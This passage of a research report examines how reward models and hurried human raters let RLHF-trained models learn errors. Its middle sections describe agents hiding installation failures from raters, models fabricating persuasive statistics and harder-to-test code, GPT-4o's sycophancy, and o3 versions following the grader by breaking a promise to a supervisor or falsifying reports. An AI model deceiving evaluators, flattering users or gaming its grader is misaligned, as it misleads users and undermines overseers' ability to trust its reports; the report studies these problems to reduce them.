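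Malik and colleagues saw a similar effect on ability when they trained reward models on the same data from different starting models. In mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat Llama-based models ten times its size. The choice of data mattered more in other areas. One dataset helped most with safety and staying on topic, and another with factual accuracy.

Training on comparisons can weaken a bias. Revel and colleagues scored the same conversations with two versions of a reward model, the later of which had been trained further on Anthropic's comparisons. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points in the earlier version to 0.81 in the later one, while the effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09. The earlier version had already been trained on other preference data, so the original bonus may have come from that earlier data and not from the underlying language model.

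The later version still disagreed with 26% of the human labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs where both versions disagreed with it, compared with 86% of the pairs where both versions agreed with it. Many of the disputed labels may have been wrong, or GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may make the same mistakes.

A reward model can become biased even without hurried human raters. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model trained on choices that Gemma, a Google language model, made by following Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The reward model learned to reward sycophancy, although those principles discourage it.

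None of these studies varied how carefully raters checked. A developer could test the effect of checking by running the experiment suggested earlier, which varies raters' time and access to sources, and then training the same starting model on each group's choices.

### Scoring without the source

Even perfect raters can't give a reward model information that is missing from its input. Suppose raters compare two summaries of a contract, one giving the notice period as 30 days and the other as 60. They open the contract, find that the period is 60 days, and choose correctly. If the reward model sees only the request and the summaries, it can't look up the notice period. At best it learns which period is more common in contracts, so it will be wrong about the exceptions.

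A reward model can compare a claim with its source when the source is in the prompt, as the Reddit posts were in 2019. It may also have learned the relevant fact in its original training, which is how it can reject a false claim about Schrödinger's cat. Otherwise, as with a private document, a recent event or an obscure paper, it can judge a claim only by its wording.

Hou and colleagues tested four AI judges, including the trained reward model Skywork-Critic-70B, on scientific answers with citations. The judges saw the question and both answers but, unlike the human raters, had no access to the cited papers. Even so, an answer whose sources were one standard deviation more diverse than its rival's was 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points more likely to win, about three to four times the effect on the human raters. For Skywork-Critic, having one standard deviation more citations than the rival lowered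 an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 points, more than three times the human effect.

The researchers then damaged the reference lists in a smaller dataset. Scrambling the words in titles or changing the publication years made the judges 6 to 20 points less likely to choose an answer. The researchers also swapped the web addresses so that each title led to the wrong paper, an error a reader would notice immediately after clicking a link. This made the judges only 2 to 4 points less likely to choose the answer, and for two of them chance could explain the drop.

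### Correcting the score

The simplest way to control for response length is to estimate how much of the reward score it predicts and subtract that amount. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues re-tested a published method of this kind on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the method cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037.

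When answers to the same prompt were compared, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. Policy training depends on these within-prompt differences. The figure that suggests success pools answers to different prompts, and some questions need longer answers.

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model from the inside. They average its internal activations (the numbers it computes just before the score) for padded correct answers, subtract the average for short ones, and treat the difference as the direction that represents length. If p is that direction, scaled to length one, and h is the activation for a new answer, the corrected activation is

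h − (p · h)p

On school mathematics, this reduced the average within-prompt correlation between length and score from 0.076 to 0.007. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The same technique reduced the penalty for hedging but failed on sycophancy. It could not lower the reward for agreeing with users who were wrong without also lowering the reward for agreeing with users who were right, or causing other problems. Removing a preference for stated confidence had mixed results. For one reward model, the correlation between the confidence level it favoured and whether it had the right answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For another it fell from 0.35 to 0.13, so the correction also removed useful information.

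Developers can also retrain the reward model on counterfactual pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had a given bias, rewrote the rejected answer to add it, and kept the original winner. After training on these pairs, reward models disagreed with the human majority 32.5% of the time on average, down from 39.4%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, two features that the reward models had not favoured more than people did before retraining.

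Another option is to score style and substance separately. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gives one score for correctness and another for verbosity. *RM-Bench* plotted the two scores and found that right and wrong answers separated clearly on safety questions but overlapped heavily in mathematics and code. A correctness score is only as good as the reward model's ability to recognize a correct answer. *From Constitutions to Control* similarly gives each behaviour its own weight and forbids positive weights on undesirable ones, such as sycophancy, but this works only for behaviours that someone has thought to list.

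Correcting one bias can also push the trained model towards another. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized length during training, the model became more confident and less accurate. They prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a real correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, because the result also depends on which answers the policy tends to produce. To tell them apart, developers would have to optimize against the corrected score, then measure the quality of the resulting answers and other cues such as confidence. The team surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported all of this.

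### Why removing a cue is not enough

Correcting a reward model's bias toward polish can reveal a preference for the correct answer only if some raters noticed the error in the wrong one. In the earlier example, a plain correct answer, A, trailed a polished wrong one, B, by 0.25 when 20% of raters noticed B's error. A perfect correction removes the 0.85 advantage that B got from its polish, which puts A ahead by 0.6. If no raters had noticed the error, the same correction would leave the two answers tied.

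Accuracy on pairs with matched styles is a rough estimate of the accuracy a perfect style correction could achieve on hard pairs. For ArmoRM on the factual chat questions, that would be a rise from 34.6% to about 77%. Peng and colleagues instead added a separate check of facts and instructions, using GPT-4o mini, and accuracy rose to 60.2% on hard pairs and from 76.7% to 86.0% on matched pairs. Removing a style bias could not have produced the gain on matched pairs, because the answers in those pairs already had the same style.

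## How trained models change when raters miss errors

A reward model that slightly prefers polished mistakes does harm mainly when a language model is trained to earn high scores from it. Training makes these mistakes more common and can also produce ones that are harder to find than those raters originally saw.

### How a small preference grows

In the earlier example where 20% of raters noticed a polished error, the wrong answer scored 0.24 higher than the correct one. With τ at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the error by exp(0.24 / 0.1), or about 11. If the starting model wrote the error 10% of the time and the correct answer otherwise, the trained model would write the error 55% of the time.

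The outcome depends heavily on how many raters notice the error:

| Detection probability d | Raters who pick the polished error | How often the trained model writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 49% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 0.4% |

Raters' choices differ by only seven percentage points between the second and third rows, but the error is the more common answer in the second row and rare in the third. Strong training makes an error more common when most raters accept it, and almost eliminates it when 58% of them reject it.

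*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives an exact formula for any fault that an answer either has or lacks. If the starting model's answers have the fault with probability p, training changes that probability by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/τ) over answers with the mistake, m₀ is the average over answers without it, and Z is the average over all answers. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost never makes the mistake, so there is usually little to amplify. The danger is greatest for mistakes the model already makes some of the time.

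Developers can also use a reward model without further training by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters, so a lead of 0.24 has the same effect as a lead of 3. If one answer in ten contains the polished error, the highest-scoring of 16 answers will contain it 81% of the time.

These calculations give every polished error the same score, but real scores vary, and a policy trained hard enough will concentrate on whatever the reward model overrates. The learned score then keeps rising while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimization. Suppose correct answers score 0.3 and flawed ones score 0, except for one flawed answer in a thousand that scores 2 because of a quirk in the reward model. With τ at 1, training favours the correct answers. With τ at 0.1, training multiplies the weight of a correct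 answer by 20 and that of the rare overrated answer by about 485 million, so nearly all of the model's answers will be overrated ones.

Raters can often correct over-optimization by comparing new outputs. When the 2019 policy produced strings of disconnected words, anybody could see the problem, and new comparisons would have taught the reward model to reject such text. New comparisons don't help with errors that raters miss, because the same raters will miss them again.

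### When the model controls what raters see

So far, this report has treated the chance that a rater notices an error as fixed. But an AI agent working on a computer can change how visible its mistakes are. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when raters see only part of what an agent did.

In the first example, an agent has installed graphics drivers, which earns 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The rater sees only a log. If the agent runs the installation normally, the log records success or failure. If it adds an instruction to discard error messages, the log still records a success but not a failure. The rater dislikes hidden failures more than open ones, so a hidden failure subtracts a further r points.

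A log that doesn't mention CUDA is ambiguous, because the agent may have stopped after the drivers or may have hidden a failure. Suppose r is 5. Stopping is then worth 1 point in total, an open failure −4 and a hidden failure −9. A rater who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure values the silent log at

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1

The rater therefore prefers the silent log to the record of an open failure, so training teaches the agent to hide failures, even though a hidden failure is the worst outcome. In general, training rewards hiding when the rater's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 50% here. Lang and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if raters overestimate its results more than those of the truly best policy and it also looks better to them.

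More suspicious raters can cause a different problem. In the second example, the agent has installed Python and can try to add NumPy, a package for numerical work. A normal installation logs only errors, so an empty log could mean that it succeeded or that the agent never tried. Another setting prints a long record of a successful installation, which the rater would rather not read. Suppose success adds 5 points, failure subtracts 1, the long record subtracts 1, and the installation works 80% of the time. Installing with the long record is worth 3 points on average. Doing nothing leaves an empty log, which looks worth 5 points times the rater's confidence that the installation succeeded.

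The agent learns to skip the installation if that confidence is above 60%, and to print the long record if it is lower. Lang and colleagues call the second behaviour overjustification, meaning that the policy reduces how much raters underestimate it but does worse work than the best policy would. The rater would most like a quiet installation, but the agent doesn't learn to do this at any level of confidence, because doing nothing leaves the same silent log and can't fail.

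Their main theorem shows that these two problems cover every case in their model. For any policy,

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose training picks a policy that looks better to raters than the best policy but is actually worse. The raters' estimate of a policy's value minus its true value must then be larger for the trained policy than for the best one. This means raters must either overestimate the trained policy more, which is called deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is called overjustification.

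The theorem assumes that the agent's actions completely determine what the rater sees and that the agent sees everything. It also assumes that raters form a belief about what happened, work out its expected value, and choose between outputs according to the Bradley–Terry model. Finally, it assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons, treats raters as if they saw everything, and trains the policy until no other policy scores higher. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. Lang and colleagues tested the two examples in simulations with an artificial rater, and the agent switched behaviour almost exactly where the theory predicted.

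Here, "deceptive" describes an agent's effect on raters, not an intention to deceive. Scott Emmons, who worked on the paper, told Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that the definition makes no claim about whether the agent can reason about what people believe. An agent can learn deceptive behavior through trial and error alone. Emmons also described overjustification as a burden that comes with caution, because people who refuse to trust an agent blindly have to put up with some unwanted proof of its work.

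Lang and colleagues tested whether accounting for raters' limited view would fix the problem. In four simulated cases, they gave the learning method an exact description of what the rater saw and believed. Three of the four policies were optimal, although the theory had not guaranteed this in one of the three. The method failed in a version of the CUDA example because a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors, so the method can't learn from raters' choices how differently they would value the two. Real developers also don't know exactly what their raters believe.

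This model doesn't include the effort of checking. The rater can't recover a discarded error message, however long they spend. Emmons said the team was also thinking of people who can see the evidence but can't work out what it means, though the paper has no precise result about them. Casper and colleagues pointed out that a shortage of time can have the same effect as hidden evidence. The theorem only partly covers hurried raters, because some will read further into a log than others, so the agent's actions no longer fully determine what the rater sees.

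### An experiment with real evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. Their study is the most direct attempt to measure this effect in people, but it used small models.

The experiments used two tasks. In the first, the model was given a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens on average, and had to choose one of two answers and argue for it. People without a time limit had established the correct answers. In the second, the model wrote a program to solve a competition-style problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

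The team trained the reading model against two reward models, one learned from people's verdicts on arguments for answers to reading questions and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming, so they simulated one by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They based this on a pilot in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The simulated reward correlated with evaluators' later verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

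The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer, could consult the passage, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The students had ten minutes, could run their own tests, and earned up to $9.

| Training signal | Rise in share of answers that evaluators accepted | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
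|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions with the task's own reward model and by 18.3 points on programming. These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

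Evaluators seemed to try at least as hard when checking the trained model's output. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The evaluators' comments suggest why they accepted more errors. Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

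Training made errors in the model's programs harder to find. The programs had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, which made them harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. But their quick tests no longer exposed the faults. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

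Every reader had three minutes and every programmer had ten, so the experiment didn't test the effect of the time limit. The limits applied only to the people who judged the finished models, while the people whose verdicts trained the task's own reward model had as much time as they wanted. The limits probably made the errors easier to miss, since a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

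Wen and colleagues varied how thoroughly the training signal checked the answers. In a control experiment, they rewarded the reading model only for correct answers, and the programming model only for programs that passed all the benchmark's tests. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. For programming, this compares training on two easy tests with training on a full set averaging 34, so it is fairly direct evidence that shallow checks during training lead to errors that people miss.

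### A flaw in the reading experiment

Three researchers who had planned to build on this work later ran its code and found serious problems with the reading task. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it rated the great majority of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. In the researchers' own runs, the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

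The reward models couldn't check the answers either, because the story is not among the inputs listed in the appendix to Wen and colleagues' paper. Without the story, the model being trained could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could score only how good the argument sounded. Training under these conditions rewards little besides more persuasive arguments.

The three researchers reran the version of the experiment that used the Chatbot Arena reward model, but gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. They also switched to a language model that could handle longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. With the new language model but without the full stories, accuracy was much lower.

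Even then, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had in the original setup. The missing text therefore explains much of the low accuracy, but the choice of language model or the added reasoning must also have mattered.

The researchers reran only one of the three settings and didn't ask people to judge the new answers. The repaired training made the model more accurate, but we don't know whether its remaining errors were more convincing than before. For programming, the researchers found that the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they did not repeat the training. They said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there.

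Wen's team replied that developers often shorten texts to save computing power. They also said they had deliberately left the story out of the task-specific reward model to represent realistic supervision, since people with limited time can't check every answer against a long story. The critics objected that the paper never mentioned this choice, and that the people whose verdicts trained the reward model had other help judging the arguments.

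The reply is reasonable for the reward model. Many raters judge answers without reading the source, and a reward model that never sees the source is a fair, if extreme, representation of them. But the reply doesn't justify cutting the story for the model that answers. Raters' lack of time is no reason to withhold text from that model, which can often earn approval by answering correctly when it has read the whole story.

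The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original. The critique doesn't change the finding that people accepted many more of the trained models' wrong answers. The reading results show that this can happen when a model can't find the right answer and its reward model can't recognize one, but they don't show that ordinary RLHF causes it. The programming results are more convincing because the reward resembled what evaluators did and the control used a more thorough check. Still, they come from one small model, 10 evaluators and a reward designed to imitate human judgement rather than one learned from it.

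### When the raters are users

The critics agreed that training on approval can encourage misleading answers. They noted that this had already happened in commercial products, though the feedback there came from users rather than paid annotators.

Developers can help paid raters check answers by giving them instructions, sources and more time, and can audit their work. Users who click a thumbs-up button haven't agreed to any of this, and they usually click long before they find out whether the advice worked. They know better than anyone what they wanted, but they often ask a question because they can't judge the answer.

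On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI wrote that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

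According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off" before the update's release, but OpenAI released it because users in a trial had liked it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks used in training. Ziegler and colleagues had warned about this kind of evaluation in 2019.

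OpenAI's accounts don't show that the effort of checking caused the problem. Some users may have clicked thumbs-up because they enjoyed the praise, even though they knew it was exaggerated. Others may have believed the model's praise of a business plan, for example, because testing the plan would have taken months. We can't tell these cases apart from the clicks alone, and because OpenAI changed several things at once, we also can't tell how much the clicks contributed.

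*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* reports that public reward models favoured agreement over correction on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts that contained a user's mistake.

The researchers also had a reward model pick the best of several answers to each prompt. On prompts where the reward model gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user's mistake, choosing from more candidates made the selected answer more likely to agree. On the other prompts, it made agreement less likely. As in the table of detection probabilities, the same selection pressure can make a fault more or less common, depending on whether the fault raises or lowers the score.

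The paper traces the direction of the effect back to raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Under weak optimization, and if the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices, agreement increases when the average log-odds in its favour are positive. This is not the same as agreement winning most comparisons. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the mistake is glaring. The average log-odds are then

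0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.6) = −0.09

Training would make agreement slightly less common, even though raters preferred it in most pairs. A few errors that nearly all raters catch can outweigh many that they miss, as long as the reward model learns from both.

The researchers suggest that raters favour agreement with a mistake because it can seem more supportive, or because they may hold the same mistaken belief. If shared beliefs are a major cause, people who rate answers to their own questions should reward agreement more than independent raters do. The researchers leave this as a conjecture, but it is another reason to treat clicks from users differently from paid comparisons.

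Checking could help with shared mistakes, since a rater who looked up the answer might change their judgment, but it would do little about a preference for supportive answers. The paper did not vary how much raters checked, so its results don't show how much of the problem comes from each cause.

The researchers also calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with mistakes. For the polished error in the earlier example, the equivalent penalty would be 0.24 points, exactly the size of its lead. But the developer has to know which answers to penalize. An AI judge can often detect that an answer agrees with the user, but someone still has to establish that the user is wrong. For factual errors in general, a detector accurate enough to apply the penalty would have to do the checking that raters skipped.

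### Models that follow the grader

A model can learn habits that happen to earn approval, such as writing confidently, without representing how its answers are scored. It can also learn to work out what the scoring process will accept and act on that, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what developers want.

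The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, avoided this problem by teaching models that the grader and the developers had different preferences. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies wrote code in the style the grader supposedly preferred, the model was responding more to the grader than to the leadership.

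They applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more, whether the opposing preference belonged to users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the results changed much less over the run. The evidence that later versions followed the grader more was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

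The same thing happened in tests of honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the work only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3 broke it 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty. When the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, also produced a much larger gap in the late version than in the early one.

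The team also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. One of them, based on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

The grader in the o3 experiments was automated, and the team didn't vary how thoroughly it checked, so the results aren't evidence that hurried human raters make models reward-seeking. They do suggest that missed errors could do more harm if a model becomes reward-seeking. A model that has only picked up a confident style will keep using it whoever is checking, but a reward-seeking model could adjust to each new gap in the checking, including gaps that never came up in training.

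Researchers could use the same method to test this for human raters. They could teach one copy of a model that raters open the sources it cites, teach another that raters never do, and count the citations each one invents.

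## Collecting comparisons so that raters check

Before training begins, developers can reduce the number of errors raters miss, because they decide how much time raters get, what raters may look up and what raters are paid for. OpenAI changed several of these conditions after its raters rewarded copied summaries in 2019, and its second attempt is the best-known before-and-after case.

### The second attempt at Reddit summaries

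Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons, roughly as many as the 2019 team, but managed their raters very differently. They sent out large batches instead of collecting labels while the model trained, so raters no longer had to keep up with a training run. They paid raters by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished. New raters first did paid training, which sometimes showed them immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. The researchers then answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers.

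Before comparing two summaries, raters read each one without seeing the post and wrote down what they thought it meant. This exposed ambiguities that a rater might miss after reading the post. It also made it hard to choose a summary without reading it.

An hourly wage removes one reason to skip checks, since raters earn as much for time spent checking a doubtful claim as for any other work. The minimum speed still gives them some reason to hurry.

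On one sample of pairs in 2020, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The 77% isn't directly comparable with the 38% from 2019, because the earlier raters chose among four summaries and the 2020 raters chose between two. But in 2019 the researchers agreed with each other far more often than with their raters, and by 2020 that gap had disappeared.

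Researchers agreed about 95% of the time when they discussed a comparison with each other, and 65% to 80% of the time otherwise. Some of the increase may be due to politeness, but the rest suggests that one researcher had often noticed something the other had missed.

Training on comparisons also no longer produced a model that mostly copied. The team measured copying as the share of a summary's two-word sequences that appeared in the same order in the post. For the larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, the share was 46.0% after training on comparisons and 48.9% after training only on human-written summaries. For the smaller model, the shares were 53.3% and 49.0%, so training on comparisons still raised copying slightly. Raters saw the biggest improvement in coverage, which the 2019 raters had apparently not checked. They gave the larger model's summaries a perfect overall score 45%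 of the time, compared with 23% for the reference summaries.

The improvement can't all be credited to better labelling. Both models were bigger than the 2019 one and had first trained on human-written summaries, and the team also changed the training method. Nobody repeated the experiment with the new models and the old labelling method. The new labelling method also took thousands of hours of raters' time and a lot of the researchers' own.

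### Whose standard the raters apply

Researchers can use instructions to tell raters what to check, but also to tell them that something else matters more. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe training InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions. They told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because these were what the researchers "really care about". They wrote that any other order in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later. A rater who followed the training instructions could therefore prefer a more helpful answer to a more truthful one.

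InstructGPT still made things up less often than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, it added information that wasn't in the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But raters could check these answers against the prompt, and InstructGPT had also trained on answers written by people, so we can infer little from this result about claims that a rater would have to research.

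Ouyang and colleagues also stopped asking raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", because answering took too much guessing about how someone would use it. They instead asked narrower questions that raters could answer from the text, such as whether the output insulted a protected group.

Anthropic gave its raters more freedom in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, quotes the team's decision to let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The team chose workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It banned a few who did very poor work, but didn't filter workers by agreement. It hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter quality control. Combining many raters' judgments can offset mistakes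 that differ from rater to rater, but not an error that most raters miss.

Coyne argues that developers should decide whether they want raters to apply the developers' own standard, supply evidence about facts or public opinion, or make decisions on behalf of the public. Each role calls for different instructions. For factual questions, Coyne suggests wording such as "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" That may suit an expert who already knows the answer, but other raters could take it as permission to answer from memory. A collector who wants them to look things up should say so.

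### What a well-documented collection reports

According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The largest recent releases of human preference data are in Nvidia's HelpSteer series. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. At least three people judged each pair. Raters could use a search engine to check facts, but only on pages that were free to read, and they could not use language models.

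| Project | Raters | Standard | Outputs and scale | Quality control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Freelancers, on hourly pay | The researchers' own | Two, on nine points | Agreement with researchers, feedback and dismissal |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | About 40 contractors who passed a screening test | The researchers' own, helpfulness first | Four to nine, ranked | Agreement with researchers during screening |
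| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowdworkers chosen for their conversations | The workers' own reading | Two, on eight points | Very little filtering |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Over 6,400, including specialists | Written guidelines for five qualities | Two, on six points | Three to five raters per pair, outliers removed |

The HelpSteer3 rules also excluded many of the tasks that are hardest to check. Raters skipped requests for medical, legal or financial advice, questions that needed information from after July 2024, and requests for more than 2,000 words. The team had other reasons for some of these exclusions, such as safety, but they meant that careful raters with search engines judged fairly short and safe answers. A reward model trained on their choices has to extrapolate when it scores a cited report or a diagnosis.

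A reward model trained on the data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, about ten points above the best earlier result the team knew of, though newer models have scored higher. The dataset was also bigger and more varied than its predecessor, so we can't tell how much the specialists or the searching contributed to the score.

Published datasets rarely contain the data needed to tell whether raters checked the outputs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that they typically include the prompt, the outputs and the choice, often a timestamp, and sometimes an anonymous code for the rater. They usually leave out time on task, breaks and workload. Raters who are allowed to search also may not do so, and a record of minutes per comparison and pages opened would show how often they did.

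### How many outputs to show, and which answers to allow

Ouyang and colleagues showed raters between four and nine outputs at once to collect comparisons faster. Ranking K outputs gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so nine outputs give 36. This could leave raters more time for checking. A rater who fully checks nine outputs checks one output for every four comparisons, while a rater who fully checks a pair checks two outputs for one comparison, which is eight times as much checking per comparison.

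The saving disappears if the collector expects rankings sooner. A mistake also does more damage, because a rater who misses an error in one of nine outputs may get up to eight comparisons wrong. The 36 comparisons are far from independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled comparisons from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they processed all the comparisons from each prompt together instead.

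The rating scale limits what raters can report. Wang and colleagues let raters call one answer slightly better, better or much better than the other, or reject the pair because neither answer was valid. Raters could not record a tie or say that they couldn't check the answers. The strength of a preference may also partly reflect raters' training. Raters from one contractor mostly reported strong preferences, while those from another mostly reported mild ones. The team thought this could be due to how the contractors trained them or to easier prompts.

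A tie means that the rater found the answers equally good, which is different from not knowing. In the earlier example, 20% of raters notice an error in a polished answer, and 70% of the others prefer that answer. The correct answer gets 44% of the votes. Suppose half of the raters who missed the error chose "I couldn't check this" instead. The votes that remain would be

- for the correct answer, 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.32
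- for the polished answer, 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28

The correct answer now wins with 53%, although the raters did no more checking. In this example, the result flips once about 38% of the raters who missed the error say so.

Many raters who miss an error believe they checked properly, so they wouldn't use the option. Others would use it constantly if it paid as much as a real answer. A collector could pay less for it, or send those pairs to someone with more time. Stiennon and colleagues found that including even low-confidence labels was better than leaving them out, so a collector should be slow to discard hesitant answers.

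### Asking for more than a winner

In one comparison that Stiennon and colleagues published, raters chose between two summaries of a Reddit post by a woman who is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary wrongly says that she has doubts about whether to try on dresses. The other is accurate but leaves out most of her situation. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The votes don't show whether the four missed the mistake or thought it mattered less than the omissions.

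Anthropic collected its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately, as *Constitutional AI* (2022) explains. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared that approach with a single overall label and found that raters agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but 61.7% on the combined question. Raters who answer one question at a time don't have to weigh helpfulness against risk, so their higher agreement doesn't show that they checked more.

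For the first *HelpSteer* dataset (2023), about 200 raters scored several qualities separately. In the 2025 version, raters score each answer for correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, and tick boxes such as "Contains incorrect information" and "Key information is missing". If the rater found the error, a ticked box can show that an answer lost because it was wrong and not because it looked worse, which a choice alone can't show. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study had a similar checklist and still missed most of the false statements in assertive answers.

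The extra questions take time. Raters for the 2025 dataset also wrote 50 to 250 words about each answer and 10 to 50 words about their choice. That adds up to 110 to 550 words per comparison, or 4 to 22 minutes of writing at 25 words a minute. Having to explain their choice may well make raters check it, but they could look up one to seven claims on the web in the same time.

Raters can also mark the exact words that are wrong, so that a second person can check one sentence instead of the whole answer. This second check is useful because people also mark correct text, as the crowd workers in the hotel study often did. Lambert mentions feedback on individual tokens as a richer signal that needs a more complicated setup.

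Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured both the gain and the effort in a toy task in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*. They gave participants a rule for scoring mushrooms by six features, such as colour, shape and weight. One group only chose between pairs of mushrooms. A second group also said which mushroom was better on each feature, and a third added a description of the features that mattered.

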